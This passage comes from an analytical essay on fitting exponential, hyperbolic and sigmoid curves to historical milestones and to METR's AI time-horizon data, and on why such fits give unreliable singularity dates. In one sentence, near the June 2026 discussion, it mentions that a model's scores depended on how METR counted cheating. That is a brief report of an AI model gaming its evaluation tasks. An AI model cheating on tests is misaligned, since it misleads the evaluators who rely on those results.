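A list maker can produce the same spacing without any such method, simply by knowing more about recent events. Someone living in 1600 could have named as many momentous events of the previous century as we can name for the twentieth, the blog post argues, but a modern list would reduce them to "the Reformation". Suppose important events happen at a constant rate, and that the chance of an event appearing on the list is proportional to 1/T, where T is its age. The expected number of listed events between ages T₁ and T₂ is then proportional to

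∫ dT/T = ln(T₂/T₁), with the integral running from T₁ to T₂.

The number of listed events between two ages depends only on the ratio of those ages. The list will contain about as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 10 to 100 years ago, so the events will be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The chart would still show the gaps between events shrinking toward the present, even though nothing accelerated in this example.

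Nobody has measured whether memory fades as 1/T, so the argument shows how forgetting could create an apparent acceleration but doesn't prove that it explains all of it. Much of the acceleration must be real, because no plausible amount of forgetting could hide an industrial revolution in the Old Stone Age. The blog post attributes much of the acceleration within recorded history to population growth, for the reason Kremer gave. But a chart that would look straight with or without an acceleration can't be used to measure how strong the acceleration was.

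Kurzweil drew on fourteen lists, which guards against one person choosing convenient events, but the compilers all looked back from roughly the same date. If people generally remember recent events better, all fourteen lists will share that bias.

### The line extended to last month

In September 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but he thought ending the line there was cheating. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to the previous month and found that by then world-changing inventions should have been arriving about once a week.

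Kurzweil replied by email that a log-log plot may not be extended into the future. On a logarithmic scale of years before the present, each equal step to the right divides the number of years by the same factor, so the axis never reaches the present and cannot show future dates. The plot was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He wrote that a forecast needs a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, and that the forecaster must also show that the trend will not run into a limit.

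Timothy Lee thought Drum's extension was a little unfair but exposed a deeper problem. In Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), he imagined drawing the chart in 1906. He would have listed the printing press (450 years earlier), the steam engine (200), the railroad (100), the telegraph (70), the telephone (30) and radio (12). That list, he joked, pointed to humanity transcending biology around 1945. He added that log-log charts are very forgiving, because doubling or halving a number barely moves its point. He also objected that Kurzweil treated the telephone, electricity and radio as one event, when plotting them as three events about fifteen years apart would have spoiled the line.

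Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in The Technium, where he said that Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same graph in 1800, would have found the singularity happening in 1800. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument applies to anyone alive in 1800. It works only if that person chooses their own list of milestones. A modern list cut off at 1800 would no longer fall on a straight line, because its compiler chose the milestones by their distance from 2000. Kelly also attributed the effect to exponential growth, but an exponential has no end date. The apparent end date comes from measuring time backwards from the observer.

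Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that a forecaster needs a linear time axis. But under that rule, his own milestones don't support the kind of forecast he describes. The chart on page 18 uses the axes he recommends, and the gaps between milestones plunge at its right-hand edge instead of following a straight line. For extrapolation, Kurzweil pointed Kelly to a different chart, on page 50, which shows how long new technologies took to come into wide use. That chart may be better evidence, but if it is the one to extrapolate from, the milestone chart doesn't predict a date for anything, despite its title.

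### Letting the data choose the end date

The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev did what Kurzweil had said was necessary and put the milestones on a calendar. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap into a rate by dividing one year by its length, so a gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones a year. He then fitted the hyperbola

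rate = C/(t* − t)^β

and let a least-squares calculation choose the end date t*, instead of assuming that it was the present.

He used Modis's milestones, in the version Kurzweil had plotted, and a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Modis in Geneva and Panov in Moscow had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Only the origin of life had roughly the same name and date in both lists.

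| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 27 | 20 |
| End date t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| Exponent β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Constant C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so both fits look almost perfect. Korotayev at first had serious doubts about how the milestones were chosen and dated, but he became convinced that the pattern was real because the lists agreed. He also showed that the pattern is hyperbolic, whereas Kurzweil had called it exponential.

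Kelly's objection doesn't apply to Korotayev's method, since a calendar axis doesn't force the curve to end at the present, but Lee's still does. If the logarithms of the events' ages are evenly spaced, each event is r times as old as the next. The gap after an event of age T is then T(1 − 1/r), so the rate is r/(r − 1) divided by T. The exponent is exactly 1, and if each event is twice as old as the next, the constant is exactly 2. Korotayev's equation for Modis's list is almost the one we would get if the list maker had simply doubled the age each time. Independent list makers with the same habit would agree with each other just as well.

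The high R² adds little evidence for the trend. In Modis's list, the ratio of gap to age typically differs from its average by about a quarter, which is a lot of scatter for a proposed historical law. But the ages range from fifty years to ten billion, a factor of 200 million, and on a logarithmic scale the scatter is small compared with that range. Almost any list whose successive ages differ by factors between 1.5 and 4 would have a similar R². When the 2006 blog post plotted Modis's data on linear axes, a straight line had an R² of only 0.7.

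The end dates depend mostly on the last few milestones. Moving t* by ten years changes its distance from 1950 by about 13 percent but its distance from the invention of farming by only 0.1 percent, so the old milestones barely affect the estimate of when the curve ends. In Modis's list, the last gap is the 45 years between the milestone that includes the transistor and DNA (1950) and the Internet milestone (1995). With Korotayev's constant, that gap implies an end date of 2042, while the gap before it, from 1900 to 1950, implies 2003. If Modis had dated the Internet milestone to 1985, the last gap would have implied 2022. For Panov's list, Korotayev's fit gives 2027, but Panov's own calculation, which used a different technique, gave 2004.

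Korotayev has one argument that does not depend on which events people remember. Von Foerster's formula, which was fitted to population estimates, has nearly the same exponent and end date. Korotayev cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between each of Panov's revolutions and the next, close to the factor by which the gaps shrank. This match follows from what Korotayev had already found. If population is proportional to 1/(t* − t), it must grow by a factor r whenever the time left until t* shrinks by a factor r. Any list of events whose gaps shrink by a constant factor toward nearly the same end date would therefore show the same match. The population record also covers only the human part of a chart that begins billions of years earlier, and Yakovenko's analysis suggests that even in that part, population did not follow a single hyperbola.

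Korotayev doesn't expect a takeoff. World population stopped following its hyperbola decades before the date when the curve goes to infinity, and he thinks the pace of change has done the same. He treats 2027 and 2029 as rough markers of an inflection point, after which development slows.

### Modis's forecast of a slowdown

Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, also concluded that change would slow down. His chart uses yet another horizontal axis, each milestone's number in the sequence. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, the shorter the gap after a milestone, the more change it brought. On his chart, the amount of change grows roughly exponentially, about doubling with each milestone.

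A curve that is exponential when plotted against milestone number is close to a hyperbola when plotted against years, because each gap between milestones is about half the one before. Modis compared the exponential with the bell-shaped curve of a sigmoid's growth rate. Both fitted the past about equally well. The sigmoid did slightly better, which he called weak evidence, but the two curves gave very different dates for the next five milestones.

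| Milestone | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential, milestones would have been six days apart by 2022, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. In 2012, Modis saw no candidate for the 2009 milestone. His *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* returned to the question with about twenty years of additional data and found that the exponential's next few milestones had not appeared either. A milestone in 2033 was still possible, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology.

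The exponential failed this test, but the sigmoid hasn't passed it either. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, at least eight years before the sigmoid predicted one. He now expects the milestone after AI around 2050 to 2052. There is no independent rule for when an event becomes a milestone, so a forecaster can make either curve look better by recognising an event early or late.

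The peak of the bell curve may also be partly an artefact. Modis's 2012 fit put it in the mid-1990s, and the 2025 version puts it around the present. People often take decades to agree that an invention was a turning point, so any list would have too few recent milestones, and change would seem to have just begun slowing. In an afterthought to the 2012 chapter, written just after an acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook, Modis asks whether there has been any large-scale acceleration at all. He says fading memory would be enough to explain the pattern in his milestones.

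### Which years to fit

AI charts avoid the problem of memory, since testers record each model's date and score at the time. But the trend still depends on which year it starts from, and in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that choice greatly affects the growth rate. METR fitted an exponential from three different starting years to its time horizons, which measure how long humans need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The last column of the table extrapolates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in that release, 320 minutes, two years forward at each rate.

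| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth per year | 320 minutes after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,610 hours |

In forty-hour weeks, the three trends give time horizons of less than two weeks, about six weeks and about forty weeks. The longest is 23 times the shortest, although all three trends are exponentials fitted to the same chart. The uncertainty in Opus 4.5's measured horizon matters less, since its 95 percent interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of about four. METR's correction in March would lower all three results by 8 percent.

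If growth has really sped up, recent years are a better guide than the long trend, but fits to short periods are less reliable. The fit from 2023 has a doubling-time interval of 107 to 161 days, which alone puts the two-year forecast anywhere between about 120 and 600 hours. METR gives no interval for the fit from 2024, which also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's older task set and fell to 89 when METR changed the set. The revision lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 versions it covered and raised those of newer models, which makes any line drawn between them steeper.

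Starting the line in 2024 also makes progress look faster. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes, up from 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 fourteen months earlier. At the long-run rate, a new leading model should have reached about 16 minutes by then. A line that starts during a slow period will be steep even if later models only catch up to the old trend. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are both well above that trend, but part of the 89-day figure probably reflects catching up.

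Later data have not changed the longer fits much. Poleg, who follows METR's results, reports doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Determining whether the trend broke in 2024 requires a formal statistical test. The slopes alone aren't enough, because anyone who compares enough starting years will find one that gives a steep line.

### Release dates and release counts

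METR's tracker covers public models and plots them by release date. A developer may have spent months testing a model and training it further before releasing it. GPT-4, for example, finished its initial training in August 2022 and was released in March 2023. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A constant delay between finishing and releasing models would move the line to the right without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and releases it eight months later, then finishes another the following January and releases it after two months. The models are a year apart inside the company but six months apart on the chart. If the newer model has four times the horizon, the horizon actually doubled every six months, but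 the chart shows it doubling every three. A growing delay makes progress look slower and could hide an acceleration that had already happened inside the companies.

The better date depends on the chart's purpose. Customers can't use an unreleased model, so release dates suit a forecast of economic effects. Once a company's own model works, the company can use it to help develop the next one, so a forecast based on that feedback needs the internal dates, which outsiders seldom have.

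Counting releases is an even poorer guide. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) reports that the major laboratories released a frontier model every 38 days in 2023, every 29 in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 so far in 2026. Extending that trend gives a new model every day by 2029. Segreto calls this partly measurement and partly a trap. His figures cover the whole industry, so the time between releases can fall simply because more companies compete. Four companies that each release a model every four months will together average one a month, without any of them working faster.

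A company can also split the same progress into more releases. If a model line gains 12 points a year on a test, it can do so in two releases of six points each or twelve of one point each, and the slope over the year is the same. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found little sign of acceleration in data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for the months from November 2025. He reports a flat rate of releases over that period and a median of about three and a half months between large advances in the best score.

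More frequent releases can still steepen a chart of record scores for a while. Between releases, the public record stays flat while the company improves its next model. On average, the record is six months out of date with yearly releases and about two weeks with monthly ones. A company that switches from yearly to monthly releases therefore adds a one-time gain of more than five months of progress to the chart, with no change in its research. More models also mean more chances for a lucky test result, and a line through the record scores reflects some of that luck. If ten equally good models take a noisy test, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level, compared with 0.6 for two models.

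### Computing power along the bottom

Some forecasters replace years with the amount of computing used to train a model, or with the money that it cost. The idea is that time itself doesn't improve a model, whereas training it on more computing does. Suppose a model gains b points for each tenfold increase in computing C:

score = a + b · log₁₀ C.

If C grows by a constant factor g each year, the score rises linearly, by b · log₁₀ g points a year. With b at 10 points, fourfold yearly growth in computing adds 6 points a year, twofold growth adds 3, and constant computing adds none. If developers instead added the same amount of computing every year, the gains would shrink. Going from one unit to two would add 3 points, but going from ten to eleven would add only 0.4. A fixed gain per tenfold increase in computing therefore produces a steady yearly gain only while computing grows exponentially.

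Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, developed this idea for METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and so on both training computing and algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing, and new ideas may become harder to find. In the long run the algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental computing. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, both sources of progress depend on the same thing:

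growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of computing,

where c is a constant if both have grown at steady rates. If the growth rate of computing halves, so does that of the horizon.

Whitfill and his colleagues estimated OpenAI's computing for research and development from its spending, and found that this computing grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon between 2018 and 2025. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes both as growing three- to fourfold a year. The next table applies the equation from Whitfill and his colleagues to the same 320-minute starting point, with c set to 1.

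| Yearly growth in computing | Doubling time of the horizon | 320 minutes after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 196 days | 70 hours |
| 1.9 times (half the growth rate) | 393 days | 19 hours |
| 1.4 times (a quarter) | 786 days | 10 hours |

If growth in computing power slowed, a line showing capability against years would bend down. A line showing capability against computing power would stay straight, but the dots for successive years would be closer together.

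A straight line on the computing chart is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two exponential trends over the same years form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic scales. To find evidence that did not depend on time, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms. Across about four powers of ten in computing, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in the horizon within each combination of family and benchmark. This rose to 95 percent after they allowed for differences in how efficiently the models had used their computing.

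This test is better evidence of cause and effect than two parallel trends, but it is limited, and the researchers do not consider it decisive. They had to infer most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattened somewhat for the largest models, which would make a slowdown worse than the equation implies.

Their forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80 percent reliability by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because they fall further into the slow period. Extending Opus 4.5's horizon along METR's fit from 2024 gives a working month of 167 hours in early 2027. The choice of time axis and fitting period can therefore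 move the same milestone by about six years.

The slowdown is itself a forecast, but it has a practical basis. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a laboratory can rent a few chips almost at once, but larger amounts take longer to arrange. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. A new chip factory, at an investment of around $300 billion, takes four to five. If a tenfold increase in computing takes two years, computing grows 3.2-fold a year. If it takes five years, the growth is only 1.6-fold a year. Companies can shorten the wait by ordering the next expansion before finishing the current one, but they then have to commit the money before they know how well the current models will work.

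METR's newer figures are harder to reconcile with a constant c. Whitfill and his colleagues assumed that the horizon had grown at one steady rate from 2019 to 2025. If it has recently grown sevenfold or even seventeenfold a year, while computing grew three- or fourfold, the line has steepened on the computing chart too. The LessWrong post attributes the extra progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards successful attempts. Laboratories spent little on this at first, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing. They can't keep doing so once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total, and the post predicts that progress will return to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's tasks have been too short since the spring to show whether progress has slowed.

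If that account is right, computing still limits progress over the long run, with occasional bursts when developers find a better use for it. Whitfill and his colleagues assume a stronger limit. Their main model leaves out researchers' labour, and including it gives the same results only if labour slows down along with computing. AI systems that did the research themselves might not slow down too. Capability could then keep rising after the supply of chips had levelled off, and a chart with computing on the horizontal axis would show a nearly vertical line, even if the progress took years.

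## Fitting a curve with a vertical asymptote to AI data

A steep AI trend may still be an exponential, which never becomes vertical. To get a date when the trend reaches infinity, a forecaster has to fit a curve with a vertical asymptote, normally the hyperbola C/(t* − t)^q, where t* is that date. Several people did this with AI data in 2025 and 2026, and most of their dates fell within two years of the last data point. Such near dates are not alarming by themselves, because fitting a hyperbola to almost any fast-growing series produces one, even if the series is exponential.

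### Choosing C, t* and q

C sets the height of the curve, t* is the date at which it becomes infinite, and q controls how abruptly it turns upward. The usual method, least squares, picks the values that make the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data as small as possible. Taking logarithms turns the hyperbola into

log H = log C − q · log(t* − t),

so if the forecaster has guessed t* correctly, log H falls on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the time left. A computer can try one date after another, fit a line for each, and keep the date with the smallest error. To get a range of dates, the forecaster moves t* earlier and later until the fit becomes clearly worse. If the data are close to exponential, moving t* further into the future hardly worsens the fit, and the range has no upper end.

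The answer also depends on how one measures the gaps between the curve and the data. In raw units, a miss of ten minutes counts the same for every model, while in logarithms a miss of 10 percent does. The choice matters a lot because METR's time horizons run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 137 minutes for GPT-5 on its original task set. Suppose a curve puts GPT-2 at two minutes, which is 60 times too high, and GPT-5 10 percent too high. In raw units, the squared error for GPT-5 is almost 50 times that for GPT-2, but in logarithms the squared error for GPT-2 is about 1,800 times that for GPT-5.

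The early models therefore have almost no effect on a fit in raw units. This can be reasonable if only the latest values matter, but METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. For example, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to a little over twice it. Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits such errors better, and METR does this for its own trend line.

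### Why the asymptote lands just ahead

The growth rate of a hyperbola at time t is q/(t* − t). Suppose the data really follow an exponential with growth rate b, and someone draws a hyperbola with the same level and the same growth rate at the last data point, T. Setting q/(t* − T) equal to b gives

t* − T = q/b.

An exponential's doubling time is ln 2/b, or 0.693/b, so the asymptote lies 1.44 × q doubling times after the last point. With q = 1, the curve reaches infinity less than one and a half doubling times after that point.

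METR's January 2026 release gave doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, depending on the starting year. Opus 4.5, the newest model in the release, came out on 24 November 2025. Hyperbolas with q = 1 that matched those growth rates on that day would have reached infinity on 3 September, 1 June and 1 April 2026, respectively.

Repeating the fit as new data arrive is an easy way to check a predicted asymptote. If the true trend is exponential, b stays the same, so the fitted asymptote is always the same distance, q/b, ahead. Repeating the fit a year later gives a date a year later, just as the knee of an exponential moves when the chart is redrawn. If the true trend is hyperbolic, b keeps rising, q/b shrinks by one day every day, and the predicted date doesn't change.

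The hyperbola also changes character as q increases. If the level and growth rate at T stay fixed, the curve is

H(t) = H(T) · (1 − b(t − T)/q)^(−q),

and as q grows without limit this becomes H(T) · e^(b(t − T)), the ordinary exponential. A hyperbola with a very large q is an exponential in all but name, with an asymptote too far away to matter. If a fit keeps improving as q rises, the data are pushing the curve toward the exponential.

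### Infinity in November 2025

Shortly after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, a LessWrong forum user fitted hyperbolas to METR's time horizons. The idea came from condensed-matter physics, where some quantities grow as 1/(t* − t) raised to a power q near a phase transition, such as the point where a material becomes magnetic. The post reported that even the hyperbola with q = 1 had a mean squared error a third of an exponential's. For each of five values of q, it gave the asymptote and the time the curve would take to go from a one-month horizon to an infinite one.

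| q | Asymptote | From a one-month horizon to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

The formula q/b explains the spacing of these dates. An exponential fitted to the same data had a growth rate b of 1.84 a year, so each extra unit of q should delay the asymptote by 1/1.84 years, or 198 days. The dates in the table are between 181 and 196 days apart. Each is a few months earlier than q/b years after GPT-5, because least squares matches the growth rate over a stretch of data and not just at the last point. Counting back q/b years from each asymptote puts the point where the growth rates match in March or April 2025.

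The fit kept improving until q reached 40, which by the argument above meant that something close to an exponential fit the data best. But the post set q no higher than 3. One reason was that exponents in physical systems are usually around 1. The other was an assumption that a model able to do month-long tasks would soon be able to do tasks of any length, so the asymptote should follow the one-month horizon within a few months. Both are assumptions about the answer, and together they kept the date before the end of 2026. The date for q = 3 fell two days after von Foerster's doomsday.

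Another user then found that the code fitted the hyperbolas to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. The code compared the errors of both in raw units, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. The reply fitted each kind of curve both ways and measured every error in raw units.

| Curve | Error when fitted to raw values | Error when fitted to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.107 | 1.29 |
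| Hyperbola | 0.209 (q = 2) | about 6.9 |

The original post had in effect compared 0.209 with 1.29. The exponential fits better within each column. The author agreed, corrected the post and wrote that the idea had no experimental confirmation yet.

Hyperbolas with low values of q fit the logarithms of the horizons poorly because they can't match both the early and the recent models. GPT-2's horizon was about 4,100 times shorter than GPT-5's, so with q = 1, the time left before the asymptote would have to shrink 4,100-fold between the two releases. A curve through both points would become infinite about 14 hours after GPT-5's release. The fit to raw values didn't have this problem because it didn't closely match the early models. Its q = 1 curve implies a horizon of about five minutes for GPT-2, rather than two seconds.

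Later models allow a further check, because the dates in the table are enough to reconstruct the curves.

| Model | Exponential | q = 2 | q = 3 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.2 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 3.9 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5.6 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |

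The q = 1 curve had already failed, since its asymptote passed before Opus 4.5 came out. The q = 3 curve came closer to the horizons of both later models than the exponential did. The last row overstates the q = 3 curve's success, because METR had changed its tasks by then and GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours on the new set. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 3.4-fold on the new tasks, or at most 4.2-fold after METR's correction. The exponential implied 2.5-fold growth, and the q = 3 curve implied 4.4-fold.

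Progress was therefore faster than the August 2025 exponential. A faster exponential would also explain that, and two more models are too few to distinguish a faster exponential from a hyperbola. In June 2026 the q = 3 curve rose from about 50 hours to about 85. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol that month were 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, so they fall on both sides of the curve. On 7 October, five weeks before the asymptote, the curve reaches about 3,800 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, a length that METR's tasks are far too short to check.

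### When a time horizon can be infinite

An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because a model would have one if its chance of success stayed above 50 percent on tasks of any length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that an artificial general intelligence able to do everything human experts can, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. The trend would then have a vertical asymptote on the date that system was deployed. The system could do tasks of any length, but it wouldn't be arbitrarily capable.

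This is a good reason to expect an asymptote if such a system is ever built, but not to expect any particular curve before then. Horizons could grow exponentially until the last few doublings and then jump, in which case we couldn't predict the date by fitting a curve to the earlier data.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* doubts that METR's measure will ever reach infinity, because even people succeed less often on longer and harder tasks. The post, written after the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, proposes comparing a language model with METR's human testers instead. METR's curves give the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) as a straight line, α − β log t, where t is the task length. The curves for a model and for people cross at

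log t = (α_model − α_human)/(β_model − β_human).

The post uses the task length at which the model's success rate crosses the testers' as the model's horizon, because the model is more reliable than the testers on shorter tasks. If the model's success rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer, the denominator in the horizon formula reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite.

By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period. The post compared exponential and hyperbolic fits using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For METR's horizon, the two had nearly equal weights, 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola had a weight of 0.99. These weights exclude GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose measurements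 were doubtful, and according to the post they depend heavily on which models are included.

The hyperbola's asymptote fell on 2 September 2026. However, METR's testers had little incentive to finish long tasks, and the curve fitted to their results puts their chance of success on a 16-hour task at 22 percent. If people could complete such a task 50 percent of the time, the asymptote would move to 28 December 2026, and at 80 percent it would move to 16 April 2027.

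Opus 4.5's results arrived when the analysis was almost finished. Its slope β was 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the human testers and 0.58 for Codex-Max, so the denominator shrank from 0.20 to 0.02. The human-relative horizon rose from 440 minutes for Codex-Max to 444 billion minutes (about 840,000 years) for Opus 4.5. With the stronger human baseline of 50 percent at 16 hours, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly below Codex-Max's 39. METR's own estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes.

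The post tells readers not to take the 444 billion literally, but presents the jump as support for a hyperbola. The jump is at least as good a reason to distrust the measure. When a ratio's denominator is close to zero, a small change in either curve will change the ratio enormously. Here, a different guess about the human testers changes the result from 840,000 years to half an hour. Outperforming the testers at every task length would also be a modest achievement on long tasks, which matter most, because their fitted curve puts people's chance of completing a month-long task at only about 3 percent.

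### One series out of five

Pedersen made fun of such dates by calculating one to the millisecond. He chose five series: scores on the exam-style test MMLU, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written with GitHub's Copilot, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months. For each he used the hyperbola

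y = k/(t* − t) + c,

with its own scale k and offset c, but a common date t*.

The date that minimised the total error was always the latest one he allowed the computer to try. The reason is that a hyperbola seen from far away is nearly a straight line. If D is the distance from the middle of the data to the asymptote and u is the time since that middle, then

1/(D − u) = 1/D + u/D² + u²/D³ + …

Each term is smaller than the one before by a factor of u/D, so when D is large only the constant and the straight line matter. Noisy data that rise along a line therefore fit best when the asymptote is as far away as the search allows. If the search ends in 2040, a forecaster could mistake that limit for a predicted date of the singularity.

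To fix this, Pedersen looked at each series separately and counted only those whose fit was best at some finite date and got worse beyond it. Only the paper count qualified. It gave a date in 2034, and removing it moved the result back to the edge of the search range. The Copilot series had only two data points, which a curve with two free parameters fits perfectly whatever the date. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

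His rule is sound, and it would have stopped the LessWrong post at q = 40. It is weaker when someone applies it to several series and keeps the one that passes, since a few unusual points can produce a peak by chance. His joke that machines improve at a constant rate while people panic faster and faster also depends on the choice of scales, because he plotted the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line means exponential improvement. MMLU scores can't follow a hyperbola for long because they can't exceed 100 percent.

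### A plateau fitted the same way

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and fit a curve that wrongly predicts a plateau. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They minimised errors in raw minutes, and the curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. On this fit, growth in minutes had already peaked, and they argued that a plateau was at least plausible.

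A sigmoid reaches exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point, so less than one doubling remains after that date. The ceiling can be estimated from METR's values around the inflection date, 6 June. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks earlier, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released nine weeks later, had a horizon of 137 minutes. The curve typically missed the measured values by about five minutes, so its value on 6 June was probably between 100 and 140 minutes. This puts the ceiling between 200 and 280 minutes.

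Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit. Its horizon on METR's original tasks was 289 minutes, just above that range, but a single estimate is uncertain enough that this could still be consistent with the curve. Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with it. It reached 719 minutes on the newer tasks in February 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 56 percent, but raising the ceiling by the same share brings it to about 440 minutes at most, still far below Opus 4.6's horizon.

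Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts. A system's horizon is the product of its base capability, which comes from ordinary training, and a factor for reasoning, which comes from training it to work through problems step by step. Each part follows its own sigmoid:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

Their fit puts the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and projects one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning began to improve rapidly just as the gains from ordinary training were running out.

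With time in suitable units, a sigmoid σ has a relative growth rate of 1 − σ, which is close to 1 well before its inflection point and close to 0 well after. Multiplying sigmoids adds their growth rates, so if each sigmoid represents a technology, the product's growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that haven't yet reached their inflection points. With a fixed list of technologies, this rate falls as each one passes that point, and approaches zero after the last. Steady exponential growth requires new technologies to arrive about as fast as old ones pass their inflection points. Ge and colleagues conclude that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, and leave that question to people who know the field.

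Their comparison of the curves has the same mismatch as the LessWrong post, though they acknowledge this. All the errors in this table are in raw minutes squared.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | errors in minutes | 27 |
| Two parts, both sigmoid | likelihood of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | errors in logarithms | 340 |
| Two parts, both exponential | likelihood of the task results | 2,875 |

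The single sigmoid has the lowest error partly because it is the only curve that was fitted to minimize that error. The model with two exponential parts, in the bottom row, reduces to a single exponential like METR's when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's error almost exactly. Its error is eight times larger because it was fitted to a different objective. The table therefore can't be used to rank the shapes.

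Ge and colleagues say their goal was to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", and that continued exponential growth remains plausible. Their single sigmoid unintentionally illustrates that fragility, since it closely fit fifteen models but became useless within months. Their two-part model stays near METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. METR's original trend, which doubles every 207 days and reaches a one-month time horizon in mid-2029, puts the horizon at a little over four hours on that July date. Opus 4.6 already had nearly three times that horizon in February, so both curves were too low before they separated.

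### Curves that agree until the last point

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that an exponential accounted for at least 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. The hyperbola must have had a small or fixed q, since one with a very large q would have fitted about as well as the exponential.

METR decided against curves with more parameters because it had only eleven frontier models to fit. It considered a double exponential, on which the growth rate grows exponentially, but this looks the same as an ordinary exponential if the growth rate changes slowly. The early part of a sigmoid also looks exponential, and METR thought it "essentially impossible" to predict a plateau from data that showed no sign of one. The LessWrong reply confirmed both points on METR's data. A double exponential was almost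 indistinguishable by eye from the exponential, and a sigmoid had a lower error than either, though its extra parameter made a close fit easier.

The next table shows how quickly such curves separate. All three equal 1 and have the same growth rate at the last data point. The unit of time is the exponential's doubling time.

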